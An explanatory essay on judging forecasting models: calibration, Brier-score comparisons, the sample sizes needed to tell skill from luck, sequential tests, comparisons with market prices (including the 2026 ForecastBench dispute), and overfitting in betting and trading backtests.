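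We should also expect the model to do worse in those matches, because picking cases where its forecast is higher than another good forecast will pick out many where it is too high by mistake. Xie and colleagues found this when they placed simulated bets only on horses that an AI model rated well above the betting odds, which the model had not seen. Over all races, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave its favorites an 18% chance of winning, which was too low, since they won 22% of the time. On the selected bets, it forecast 17% and the horses won 7% of the time. All nine models compared were overconfident on the selected bets. For the same reason, the builder's own forecasts are also more likely to be wrong when the builder and the model disagree.

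A good calibration table can also go out of date. When the German Bundesliga resumed without spectators in 2020, home advantage disappeared. *Bookmakers' mispricing of the disappeared home advantage in the German Bundesliga* (2020) found that bets on home teams were then less likely to win than they had been at the same odds in earlier seasons, and bets on away teams were more likely to win.

Slower changes are harder to see. In Pitcan's Serie A data, home sides won 47.5% of matches in 2007–13 but only 40.2% in 2023–26. The standard error of the home-win rate over a 380-match season is about 2.5 points, so a builder would notice a drop of 7 points in one year but not a drop of half a point a year. To handle slow changes, Pitcan's model gives old matches less weight, halving it every 347 days. A builder can weight a calibration table the same way, but then the table never reflects more than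 about 520 matches' worth of evidence, however many seasons the log covers.

### How well calibrated are language models?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can state a probability that their answer is right. Michael and colleagues tested how accurate these probabilities were for models from 2024 and 2025, in a preregistered study, meaning that they fixed the analysis in advance. Across six sets of questions, including science trivia, law-school logic puzzles and the lifespan task, the models were on average 88% confident and 79% correct. They were too confident on the logic puzzles and not confident enough on the science questions. Models trained to reason at length did much better on the lifespan task, where their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the true chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

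ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Guessing at random among the four options and always saying 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. The study treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards knowing the answers, so these scores can't show which model has the most honest confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 was in fact underconfident on all four types of question.

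Forecasts of real events are closer to the football builder's problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, with no way to look things up. On about 1,500 questions settled after the training data ended, Anthropic's Claude Opus had a Brier score of 0.193, with an uncertainty of 0.215, a resolution of 0.034 and a reliability term of 0.012. Its probabilities were therefore fairly well calibrated but not very informative, and perfect recalibration would have improved the score only to 0.181. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) let four models search the web before each of the tournament's 104 matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest calibration error of the four but the worst Brier score.

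The most extreme miscalibration comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. Its forecasts averaged 61.7% on the 87 problems that remained after checks, but it settled only nine (10.3%), with machine-checked proofs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

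Still, its forecasts contained some information. It settled three of the eight problems it had rated at 80–89%, but only two of the 42 it had rated at 50–59%. Splitting the score by the study's five probability bands gives an uncertainty of about 0.093, a resolution of 0.010 and a reliability term of 0.267. Recalibration could therefore remove nearly all of the excess error. But even a perfect correction in hindsight would bring the score only to about 0.083, slightly better than the 0.093 from forecasting 10.3% for every problem. A mathematician could use these forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

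Developers can also improve calibration by changing the model itself. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training a small model on about 2,100 forecasting questions cut its average calibration error from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match that signal greatly improved calibration.

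## How many predictions does it take to tell skill from luck?

In the 200-match log, the model's Brier score was 0.2270 and the builder's was 0.2320. To judge whether that gap of 0.005 reflects a difference in skill, the builder needs to know how large a gap luck alone tends to produce.

Over a few games, luck can produce almost any ranking of forecasters. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) lists several sets of forecasts for the 2019 World Series, which the Washington Nationals won by four games to three. One set comes from an invented Nationals fan, who gives the team a 60–80% chance in every game. The fan's Brier score is 0.274, where lower is better. The betting odds score 0.295, and FiveThirtyEight, a news site known for its statistical forecasts, scores 0.302. A forecast of 50% for every game would have scored 0.25, better than all three.

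### How fast luck averages out

MacKay derives a limit on the size of this luck. Let b be the builder's probability for an event, m the model's, and X the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The builder's score minus the model's is

(X − b)² − (X − m)² = (b − m)(b + m − 2X)

With b at 45% and m at 62%, this is +0.158 after a home win and −0.182 after any other result. A single match therefore moves the gap by 0.34, twice the difference between the forecasts. If p is the true chance of a home win, the standard deviation is 2 × 0.17 × √(p(1 − p)). The square root is never more than a half, so the standard deviation is never more than 0.17, the difference itself. Averaging over N independent matches gives

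standard deviation of the average gap ≤ δ/√N

where δ is the root mean square difference between the forecasts (square each difference, average the squares and take the root). The builder can calculate this limit without knowing any true probabilities. It is also within 10% of the exact figure whenever the true chances lie between 30% and 70%.

In the 200-match log, δ is at least 0.2 no matter how the builder's forecasts line up with the model's. The standard deviation is therefore at least about 0.015, three times the gap between the scores, so the log is nearly useless for deciding whether the builder or the model forecasts better.

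### How many matches the builder needs

A difference in skill produces only a small gap. If the model always gives the true probability and the builder is off by 0.10, the formula above gives an expected gap of 0.10², or 0.01. In a single match, luck typically shifts the gap by about ten times that amount.

To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher, which makes 2.8. So we need

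0.01 = 2.8 × 0.10/√N

which gives √N = 28 and N of about 780. That is nearly three regular seasons of the NFL, the American football league, at 272 games each. Halving the builder's error quadruples the number of matches.

| Builder's error (model exactly right) | Expected gap in Brier score | Matches for an 80% chance of detecting it | Seasons of 380 matches | Chance that the model leads after 100 matches |
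|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 200 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 780 | 2 | 84% |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 3,100 | 8 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 19,600 | 52 | 58% |

No real model is exactly right, so these numbers are optimistic. Suppose the model is off by 0.08 and the builder by 0.10, and their errors are unrelated. The expected gap falls to 0.01 − 0.0064 = 0.0036, while δ rises to 0.128. The builder would then need about 9,900 matches, or 26 seasons.

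A builder who has to act on one of the two forecasts this Saturday, with no other evidence, should follow whoever is ahead, even without proof that the leader is more skilled. The last column shows that after 100 matches against a forecaster who is off by 0.10, the better one is ahead 84% of the time. MacKay likewise gives the worse forecaster a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

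### A World Cup won by 0.002

MacKay applied this reasoning to his department's World Cup tournament, which he won in 2010 with an average score of 0.298 over 64 matches. Giving each of the three results a one-third chance would have scored 0.333, and using historical frequencies would have scored 0.327.

He estimated that a winner needed a lead of about 0.02, or two standard deviations, to be almost certainly the best forecaster. He won by 0.002, over a head of department who had copied the bookmakers' probabilities, and he concludes that he probably got lucky. The effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of matches, so a true advantage of 0.002 would become clear only after a hundred World Cups of that size.

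### Professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run a more careful contest six times since 2024. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the spring 2026 round, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots are programs that use language models to research questions and forecast the answers. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records, answered 99 of those questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' answers.

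Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only questions that the professionals did not answer, then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the answer that turned out to be right. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the right answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did (for example, 41% instead of 50%). A score of −1 means about 1% less.

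| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the interval beside it follows from the p-value given there, 0.935. The bots have clearly improved. Their score rose by nearly 19 points, about four standard errors, between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The team that runs ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, also thinks AI models probably now forecast as well as elite human forecasters.

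### Finding no difference

A p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equal, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points 93.5% of the time. This is not the probability that the teams are equal. Luck would also often produce a gap as small as 0.26 points if one team were a few points better.

A non-significant result can be misleading, as the contest in the fourth quarter of 2024 shows. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's analyses, gives a p-value of 0.079 for that contest, just short of significance. The bots lost the next two contests by 18 and 20 points, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from the earlier result that they had caught up.

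The football builder faces the same problem. If the builder's forecasts are off by 0.10 and the model's are exactly right, a test on 100 matches will find no significant difference 83% of the time. A builder who treats that result as a tie will usually miss that the model is better.

Before looking at the results, the builder decides how large a gap between the forecasters would matter. They count as practically equal only if the whole interval lies within that limit on either side of zero. With a limit of 5 points, the bots' spring results would meet this test and their summer results would not. The summer score is closer to zero, but it is weaker evidence of equality because its interval is much wider. Narrowing the spring interval to 1 point either side would take about 1,300 shared questions, or 13 contests of the same size.

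### When 780 matches are worth fewer

The δ/√N limit assumes that luck is independent from match to match. Suppose a striker leaves a team and the model has no input for transfers, so the builder rates the team lower than the model does for its next ten matches. If the team copes well without him, the builder will probably be wrong in most of them, so the ten matches count as closer to one disagreement than to ten.

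If matches come in groups of k, and the score gaps within a group have a correlation of r, then N matches carry as much information as

N/(1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, 780 matches are worth about 210. Metaculus had a similar problem with questions that were likely to turn out the same way, and gave some of them weights to compensate.

Trying many models also makes luck look like skill. Suppose a builder tests 20 versions against their own forecasts and none is really better. Each has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, so the chance that at least one does can be as high as 40%. In spring 2026, Metaculus surveyed the bots' makers and tested whether 33 features of the bots were linked to performance. Four had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce one or two, but none was significant after correcting for the number of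 tests.

The remedy is to choose the best version on one set of matches and test it on another, as Metaculus did when it picked its bot team. Each test set works only once. If the chosen version does poorly and the builder picks a different one because of that result, the test set has helped choose the version, and only new matches can give a fair test.

### Getting more from each match

The builder can save a lot of time by comparing their own forecasts with the model's on the same matches. For example, in matches where the home side has an 80% chance of winning, the model might forecast 80% and the builder 70%.

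| | Home win | Any other result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's Brier score | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Builder's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Builder's minus model's | +0.05 | −0.15 | 0.08 |

When the model and the builder forecast the same matches, an upset hurts both scores, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the luck. Detecting the expected gap of 0.01 then takes about 500 matches. If they forecast different matches, each would need about 6,500. Sharing matches helps much less when every match is close to even, because forecasts near 50% get similar Brier scores whatever the result.

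Large disagreements also provide much more evidence than small ones. If one of the forecasters is exactly right, a disagreement of d adds d² to the expected total gap and about the same amount to its variance. The squared disagreements must then add up to about 7.85 for the 80% chance of detection. That takes 780 matches if the forecasters disagree by 0.10 on each, 270 if they disagree by 0.17, or 87 if they disagree by 0.30.

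The builder can estimate how informative a season will be before it is over. If the squared disagreements add up to only 1 by Christmas, the final table is unlikely to separate skill from luck. A builder with limited time will learn more from forecasting matches where they expect to differ from the model, such as those with late team news, though the result will then apply only to matches of that kind.

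### Checking the score every week

An ordinary 5% test assumes that the builder checks the result once, after a number of matches fixed in advance. Most builders will check the running score after every round and be tempted to stop when it looks decisive. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 19%, and more checks raise it further. In a simulation by Choe and Ramdas, ordinary 95% intervals missed the true gap at some point far more than 5% of the time.

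There are tests that stay valid however often the builder looks, and the easiest way to understand them is as a bet. When the builder says 45% and the model says 62%, the two have the same expected Brier score if the true chance is exactly halfway, at 53.5%. Imagine a bettor who starts with £1 of play money and backs the model at fair odds for 53.5%. The bettor stakes enough for the money to grow by 16% after a home win and shrink by 18% after any other result. (When the model's forecast is the lower one, the bettor bets against the home side.)

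If the model is no better than the builder, the true chance is 53.5% or less and the bettor can't expect to make money, so the chance that the £1 ever grows to £20 is at most 1 in 20. The builder can check after every match and stop as soon as the money reaches £20, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the model is better. If the model's 62% is exactly right, reaching £20 takes about 200 such matches on average. Statisticians call the bettor's money an e-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as winnings in a game that is fair when the hypothesis under test is true.

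Reaching £20 rules out only the claim that the model is never better than the builder. Choe and Ramdas point out that a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on every other day also makes that claim false. Their own method tests which forecaster has been better on average, and gives an interval for the gap that stays valid even if it is checked after every match. The interval has to be wider to allow this, and even at its best the simplest version is about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary one.

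They used a sharper version to compare FiveThirtyEight with the closing betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The odds had the better Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, but it took about 10,000 games, or four seasons, for the interval to clearly favor the odds. Baseball is so noisy that a forecaster who said 50% for every game would have scored only about 0.01 worse than the odds.

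Which forecaster is better can also change over time. Choe and Ramdas compared two statistical methods for correcting rain forecasts in Brussels. One was clearly better by 2012, had no clear advantage from late 2012 to late 2015, and was clearly better again in 2016. Their comparison shows which method has done better so far, and it is a separate assumption that this will continue. The builder of a football model has reason to doubt that assumption after a new manager arrives or a rule changes.

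Late outcomes make continuous checking harder, because the bettor needs to know the result of one bet before placing the next. This is a problem for someone who forecasts every month what prices will be a year later, though not for someone who forecasts Saturday's matches. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that the simple test fails in such cases, and that one way of repairing it makes it much less likely to detect a real problem.

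### The log the builder should keep

All of these methods need a record that the builder made before the results came in. The two invented entries below have their columns in the order the builder fills them in.

| Match | Model version | Builder's own forecast | Model's forecast | Forecast acted on | Reason for override | Home win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 45% | 62% | 57% | Goalkeeper injured | No |
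| 2 | 3.1 | 51% | 48% | 48% | None | Yes |

The builder has to record their own forecast before seeing the model's. Otherwise, seeing the model's 62% will probably lead them to raise their 45%. If they raise it to 55%, the disagreement shrinks from 17 points to 7, and the number of such matches needed rises from about 270 to 1,600. They could also no longer use the log to measure their own judgment. If they also record the forecast they finally acted on, they can score it alongside the model's forecast and their original one, and find out whether their overrides help.

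The version number matters because a track record belongs to one version of a model. Metaculus kept its in-house bots unchanged for the whole spring season but let other makers update theirs, so the other makers' scores partly measure how well they improved their bots during the season. The builder of a football model who wants to change it can keep the old version running and score both versions on new matches. Running the new version on old matches is a weaker test, because the builder already knew those results when making the change. Even new matches will rarely show which version is better, since it takes about 8,700 of them to tell apart two versions that typically differ by 3 points, so the builder will have to judge most changes by the reasons for making them.

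The builder should also log every match of the kind they chose to test, including the ones they would rather skip. One bot in the spring contest had a top-five average score but answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score partly for this reason.

Embarrassing mistakes should stay in the log too. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions a bot that lost 80 points on one question because of a units error. If a mistyped fixture makes the football model give the bottom club a 98% chance of winning, the builder can correct the code and start version 3.2. But the 98% forecast still counts against version 3.1, because a builder who had deferred to that version would have acted on it.

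## What does it show to beat a bookmaker or a market price?

For football matches, elections and shares, the builder can compare the model's forecast and their own judgment with a third forecast, the market price, which is usually the hardest to beat. Anyone who can tell that a price is too low has a reason to buy, and their buying pushes the price up. Prices therefore reflect what many people know. People who are often wrong lose the money they would need to keep moving prices.

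The World Cup test by Ding and colleagues shows how hard this baseline is to beat. None of the four AI models, all with web access, had a better Brier score than the betting odds. The odds scored 0.4688, summed over the three possible results, and the best model scored 0.4705. That gap is far too small to show that the odds were better. But each model's probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the odds, so its forecasts were mostly the odds with small changes.

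### From odds to probabilities

Most European bookmakers quote decimal odds, the total they pay back for each £1 staked if the bet wins. Dividing £1 by the odds gives the price of a bet that pays £1 if it wins.

| Result | Decimal odds | Price of a £1 ticket | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.90 | 52.6p | 50.1% |
| Draw | 3.50 | 28.6p | 27.2% |
| Away win | 4.20 | 23.8p | 22.7% |
| Total | | 105p | 100% |

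Someone who buys all three tickets pays £1.05 and gets back £1 whatever happens. The extra 5p is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each price by 1.05 removes the margin if the bookmaker has spread it in proportion to the prices. Bookmakers often add proportionally more to the prices of outsiders, in which case dividing by 1.05 slightly overstates an outsider's chances.

There are two ways to beat this bookmaker: forecasting more accurately than the 50.1%, and making money at a price of 52.6p. If the true chance of a home win is 51.5%, a model that gives exactly that figure is more accurate than the odds, but betting on the home team still loses money on average. A model with a worse Brier score than the odds can also make money, if its forecasts are right in the few matches where they differ enough from the price to justify a bet. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) tries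 to exploit this by making a model's errors differ from the market's.

Accuracy is the test that matters for deciding what to believe. If the price is more accurate than both the builder and the model, the builder should normally defer to the price. But a model that is less accurate than the price may still be more accurate than its builder, which is useful to know for matches on which nobody offers odds.

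### How many bets does it take?

In American football the standard bet is on the point spread, a head start that the bookmaker gives the weaker team to make the bet roughly even. The bettor stakes $110 to win $100, so to break even they must win

110/(110 + 100) = 52.4%

of their bets. A bettor who wins 54% in the long run makes an average of $3.40 on each $110. But the standard error of a win rate over n bets is about 0.5/√n, and 54% is only 1.6 percentage points above break-even. For those 1.6 points to equal two standard errors takes about 3,800 bets.

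| True win rate | Average profit per $110 bet | Bets needed | NFL seasons of 272 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | $1.30 | 26,000 | 96 |
| 54% | $3.40 | 3,800 | 14 |
| 55% | $5.50 | 1,440 | 5 |
| 57% | $9.70 | 460 | 2 |

Even after 3,800 bets, about half of bettors with a true win rate of 54% will, through bad luck, be less than two standard errors above break-even. A profit over a short run is very weak evidence of skill. After 100 bets, about 62% of these bettors are ahead, but so are 31% of people who pick sides by tossing a coin.

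The World Cup bets had the same problem. Each AI model could stake up to $100 of play money per match. Grok made 10.3% on the money it staked and Claude lost 18.1%, although all four models had the same favorite in 92% of matches. Grok's profit is weak evidence of skill. Favorites happened to win more often than their odds implied, so staking $100 on the bookmakers' favorite in every match would have made $1,041, or 10%, without any forecasting.

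Claude's loss is a little more informative. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but placed 58% of its bets on results other than the bookmakers' favorite, and those bets lost 24%. ChatGPT and Gemini also lost money on such bets. Grok made 33% on them but placed only five.

### Closing odds as a faster test

A bettor can learn more quickly by comparing the odds they took with the closing odds, the last available before the match starts. By then, bettors have reacted to the line-ups, the weather and each other. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) found that closing odds, averaged across bookmakers, closely matched how often football results happened.

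If closing odds are accurate, they can be used in place of results, with far less noise. For the bettor who wins 54% of spread bets, each result is either 0 or 1, so it typically differs from 54% by about 50 points. The closing probabilities of the same bets, after removing the margin, might vary by only 4 points around 54%. The bettor would then need about 25 bets instead of 3,800 for the average closing probability to be two standard errors above break-even.

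The football builder can use the same shortcut without betting. Suppose the builder says 45%, the model says 62% and the closing odds imply 57%. In place of the result, the builder puts 0.57 into the formula for the gap between two Brier scores:

(0.45 − 0.57)² − (0.62 − 0.57)² = 0.0144 − 0.0025 = 0.0119

This match favors the model by 0.0119, whoever wins it. If closing probabilities are typically within 10 points of what the builder would expect, detecting an error of 0.10 takes about 30 matches instead of 780. The builder has to make both forecasts without looking at the odds, or whichever forecast was copied more closely from them will score better.

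The most common mistake in judging a bettor against closing odds is to forget the bookmaker's margin. Suppose a bettor stakes $110 to win $100, and by kickoff others have to stake $115 to win $100 on the same side and $105 on the other. The bettor got better odds than the closing ones. With the margin removed, however, the closing odds imply a 51.1% chance of winning, and the bettor needs 52.4% to break even. A bettor can therefore get better odds than the closing ones every week and still lose money over time.

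The odds may also move because of the bet itself. In a small market, a large stake or a popular tip pushes the price toward the bettor's view, whether or not that view is right. And someone who takes out-of-date odds minutes after an injury announcement will beat the closing odds by acting quickly, which isn't evidence that their model is accurate.

In other cases the closing odds are wrong or add little to the opening odds. When the Bundesliga resumed without spectators, bookmakers overrated home teams, so a model that correctly gave those teams lower chances would have seemed wrong when compared with the closing odds until the bookmakers adjusted. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) found no significant difference in accuracy between opening and closing point spreads. The spread moved by two points or more in only about 10% of games, so the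 study could easily have missed a small improvement. Still, where the price barely moves, beating the closing price is weak evidence of skill.

### The ForecastBench dispute

In 2026 people argued publicly about whether AI systems had caught up with the best human forecasters, and much of the argument was about a market price. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench releases 500 new questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will rise by a given date. The other half are market questions, taken from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar sites. On the main leaderboard, forecasters see a recent market price with each market question.

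The human scores come from 39 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reported that the superforecasters clearly beat the best AI model of the time.

On July 16, 2026, the ForecastBench team announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. The gap between the best system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters could easily be luck (p = 0.41). The same test gave p-values of 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

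According to the announcement, the human forecasts were two years old, the comparison grew less reliable with time, and many of the confidence intervals overlapped, so the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. As with the Metaculus contests, though, a high p-value does not show that two forecasters are equally accurate.

Good Judgment published *Not So Fast* eight days later. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. Its main objection was that the AI systems keep improving, while the human score is a snapshot of people working mostly alone, with little chance to discuss or update their forecasts. It also objected that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were simply copying market prices.

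The age of the human score matters less than Good Judgment suggests. People in 2026 probably don't forecast much better than people in 2024, unless they use AI. A bigger problem is that the newest systems and the superforecasters answered entirely different questions. ForecastBench corrects for this on market questions by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. A forecaster who scores 0.12 where the market scored 0.14 therefore ranks above one who scores 0.08 where the market scored 0.09. The correction is sensible, but it assumes that beating the market by 0.01 is equally hard on both sets of questions.

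The objection about copying was stronger. The benchmark's own team had found copying in 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and that it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Cassi's method also uses the price, though less directly. According to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, an earlier version of Cassi's system made its own forecast, then let a language model revise that forecast if it was far from the market price. This step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

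### Did anyone beat the price?

In August, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared every entry with the market. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the post gives its method and links to its code. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None scored significantly better after a correction for running 527 tests.

Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of those claimed. With 527 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, to count by itself. If the second smallest is below twice that, the two smallest both count, and so on. The smallest p-value for beating the market was Cassi's, at 0.004, and the next was the superforecasters', at 0.017.

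| Forecaster | Average Brier score minus the market's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.022 | −0.040 to −0.006 |
| Superforecasters | −0.017 | −0.035 to −0.002 |

Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument holds for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited in 2024 as the standard for comparison, but not for Cassi. The July announcement singled out Cassi because it topped the same leaderboard, so it had already been selected from hundreds of entries. The evidence that superforecasters beat the price is therefore a little better than the p-values indicate, but it rests on only 57 questions.

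In the headline result, the 442 scored worse than the price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus mistakenly describes this as the price they were shown in the prompt, which was ten days older and less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.077). The older price was easier to beat, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, about three-quarters, still did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

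So AI systems could match the superforecasters while almost none of them beat the price. Giving a model the price can also hide how weak its own forecasts are. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the benchmark's own test models scored about 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

A system's forecasts can be less accurate than the market price and still contain information that the price lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the system beat the price, with a Brier score of 0.075 against 0.097. On a harder set from a heavily traded market, it lost, with 0.126 against 0.111, but combining its forecasts with the price beat the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost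 No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) found that general-purpose AI models added almost nothing to the price over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, so whether a model adds information may depend on the system built around it.

A builder can run the same test by checking whether a mixture, say 80% price and 20% model, scores better on new matches than the price does. If it does, the model deserves some weight even though the model alone scores worse than the price.

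The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026, which would settle some of this, but it had published no results by early December. After talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on November 19 that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans, and still cited the July announcement as evidence.

Good Judgment's more recent *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket the day before the election. But there were only 16 races, and they were not independent. The superforecasters gave the Democrats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan higher chances than the market did, and all four won, so one correct guess about the national mood could explain most of the gap.

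### How long does a trading record need to be?

Investors usually judge a trading model by its Sharpe ratio. This is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. A fund that beats government bills by 5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Over T years, the standard error of the average return is the standard deviation divided by √T. The t-statistic, which counts how many standard errors the average lies above zero, is therefore

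t = Sharpe ratio × √T

A model with a ratio of 0.5 takes 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Even a model with a ratio of 1, which most investors would be very happy with, does worse than the safe investment about one year in six. The figures below assume that returns follow a bell curve.

| Sharpe ratio | Years to reach t = 2 | Chance of a losing month | Chance of a losing year |
|---|---|---|---|
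| 0.5 | 16 | 44% | 31% |
| 1 | 4 | 39% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 28% | 2% |

Making more independent bets each year shortens the wait. The bettor with a true 54% record who stakes the same amount on all 272 NFL games has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.54, so they need 14 seasons. With ten times as many equally good bets a year, they would need less than a season and a half. Measuring returns every month doesn't shorten the wait, because although it gives 12 times as many numbers, each month's return is much noisier relative to its average.

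### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Most people run a backtest instead of waiting 16 years. A backtest calculates what a strategy would have earned on past prices. This is risky because a builder can try many strategies in an afternoon. Combining five ways of weighting recent results, five thresholds for placing a bet and four sets of leagues already gives 100 versions.

Suppose all 100 versions have a true Sharpe ratio of zero and their results are independent. Each version's t-statistic is then pure luck, with a standard deviation of 1. There is a 90% chance that at least one exceeds 2, and the highest will be about 2.5 on average. In a five-year backtest, that gives the best version a Sharpe ratio of 2.5/√5, or 1.1, even though its expected return on new data is zero.

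The finance researchers David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado have proposed several corrections. One, in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), compares the winner with the best result expected from luck alone in the same number of trials. Suppose the best of the 100 versions had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, for a t-statistic of 3.35. On its own, that would give more than 99.9% confidence that the strategy works. The simplest form of the correction subtracts the 2.5 expected from luck, and the remaining 0.8 gives only about 79% confidence. The full form also allows for strategies with small steady gains and rare large losses, whose records can look good for years.

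*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) uses the same idea to limit how many versions of a model a builder should try. With five years of data, a builder who tries more than about 45 independent versions should expect the best one to have a Sharpe ratio of at least 1 even if none of them works.

Another of their methods estimates how likely a whole search is to pick a poor version. The builder cuts the history into, say, 16 blocks and picks the version that does best on eight of them. They then check how it ranks against the other versions on the remaining eight, and repeat this for every way of choosing the first eight. If the chosen version ranks in the bottom half about half the time, the search does no better than choosing a version at random.

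The first two corrections depend on a complete count of the versions tried, including those the builder quickly abandoned. Near-copies of one strategy count for less than independent ones, so the right number is usually a judgment call. Someone who buys a strategy from a firm that shows only its successful ones can't make these corrections.

One published strategy for betting on women's tennis relied partly on a measure of each player's "buzz" on Wikipedia. It made money from January 2019 to February 2020, on matches that had not been used to fit it. *Not feeling the buzz* (2023) ran the strategy on later matches, up to August 2023, and found no further profit. The buzz measure no longer had any detectable link to mispriced odds. The market may have adjusted, or the earlier profit may have been luck. Either way, passing one test on new data did not show that the strategy would keep making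 money.

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, had five AI models build their own betting models for the 2023–24 Premier League season, five times each. The AI models had results going back 30 years and detailed player statistics. Most tested their strategies on earlier seasons, often with a profit. When the season was played out, only 3 of the 25 attempts made money. Average losses ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% explains part of this, but the forecasts behind the bets were also less accurate than the odds. (The study predates the strongest current models, which may do better.)

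Some of the apparent bargains came from gaps in the data. Luton Town had last played in the top division in 1992, so the 30 years of league results included no Luton matches. One AI model recognised that its apparent advantage on Luton was false and stopped betting on the club, but kept betting on two other promoted teams with a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly judged a bet on Burnley implausible but placed it anyway to follow its strategy. When a predictive model's estimate differs sharply from a price, the builder should first check whether the model has any data on the case.

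### August 2007

A model with a long and genuine record of profit can still start losing money fast. In the week of August 6, 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered huge losses, including a Goldman Sachs fund that lost about 30%, even though the stock market ended the week slightly higher.

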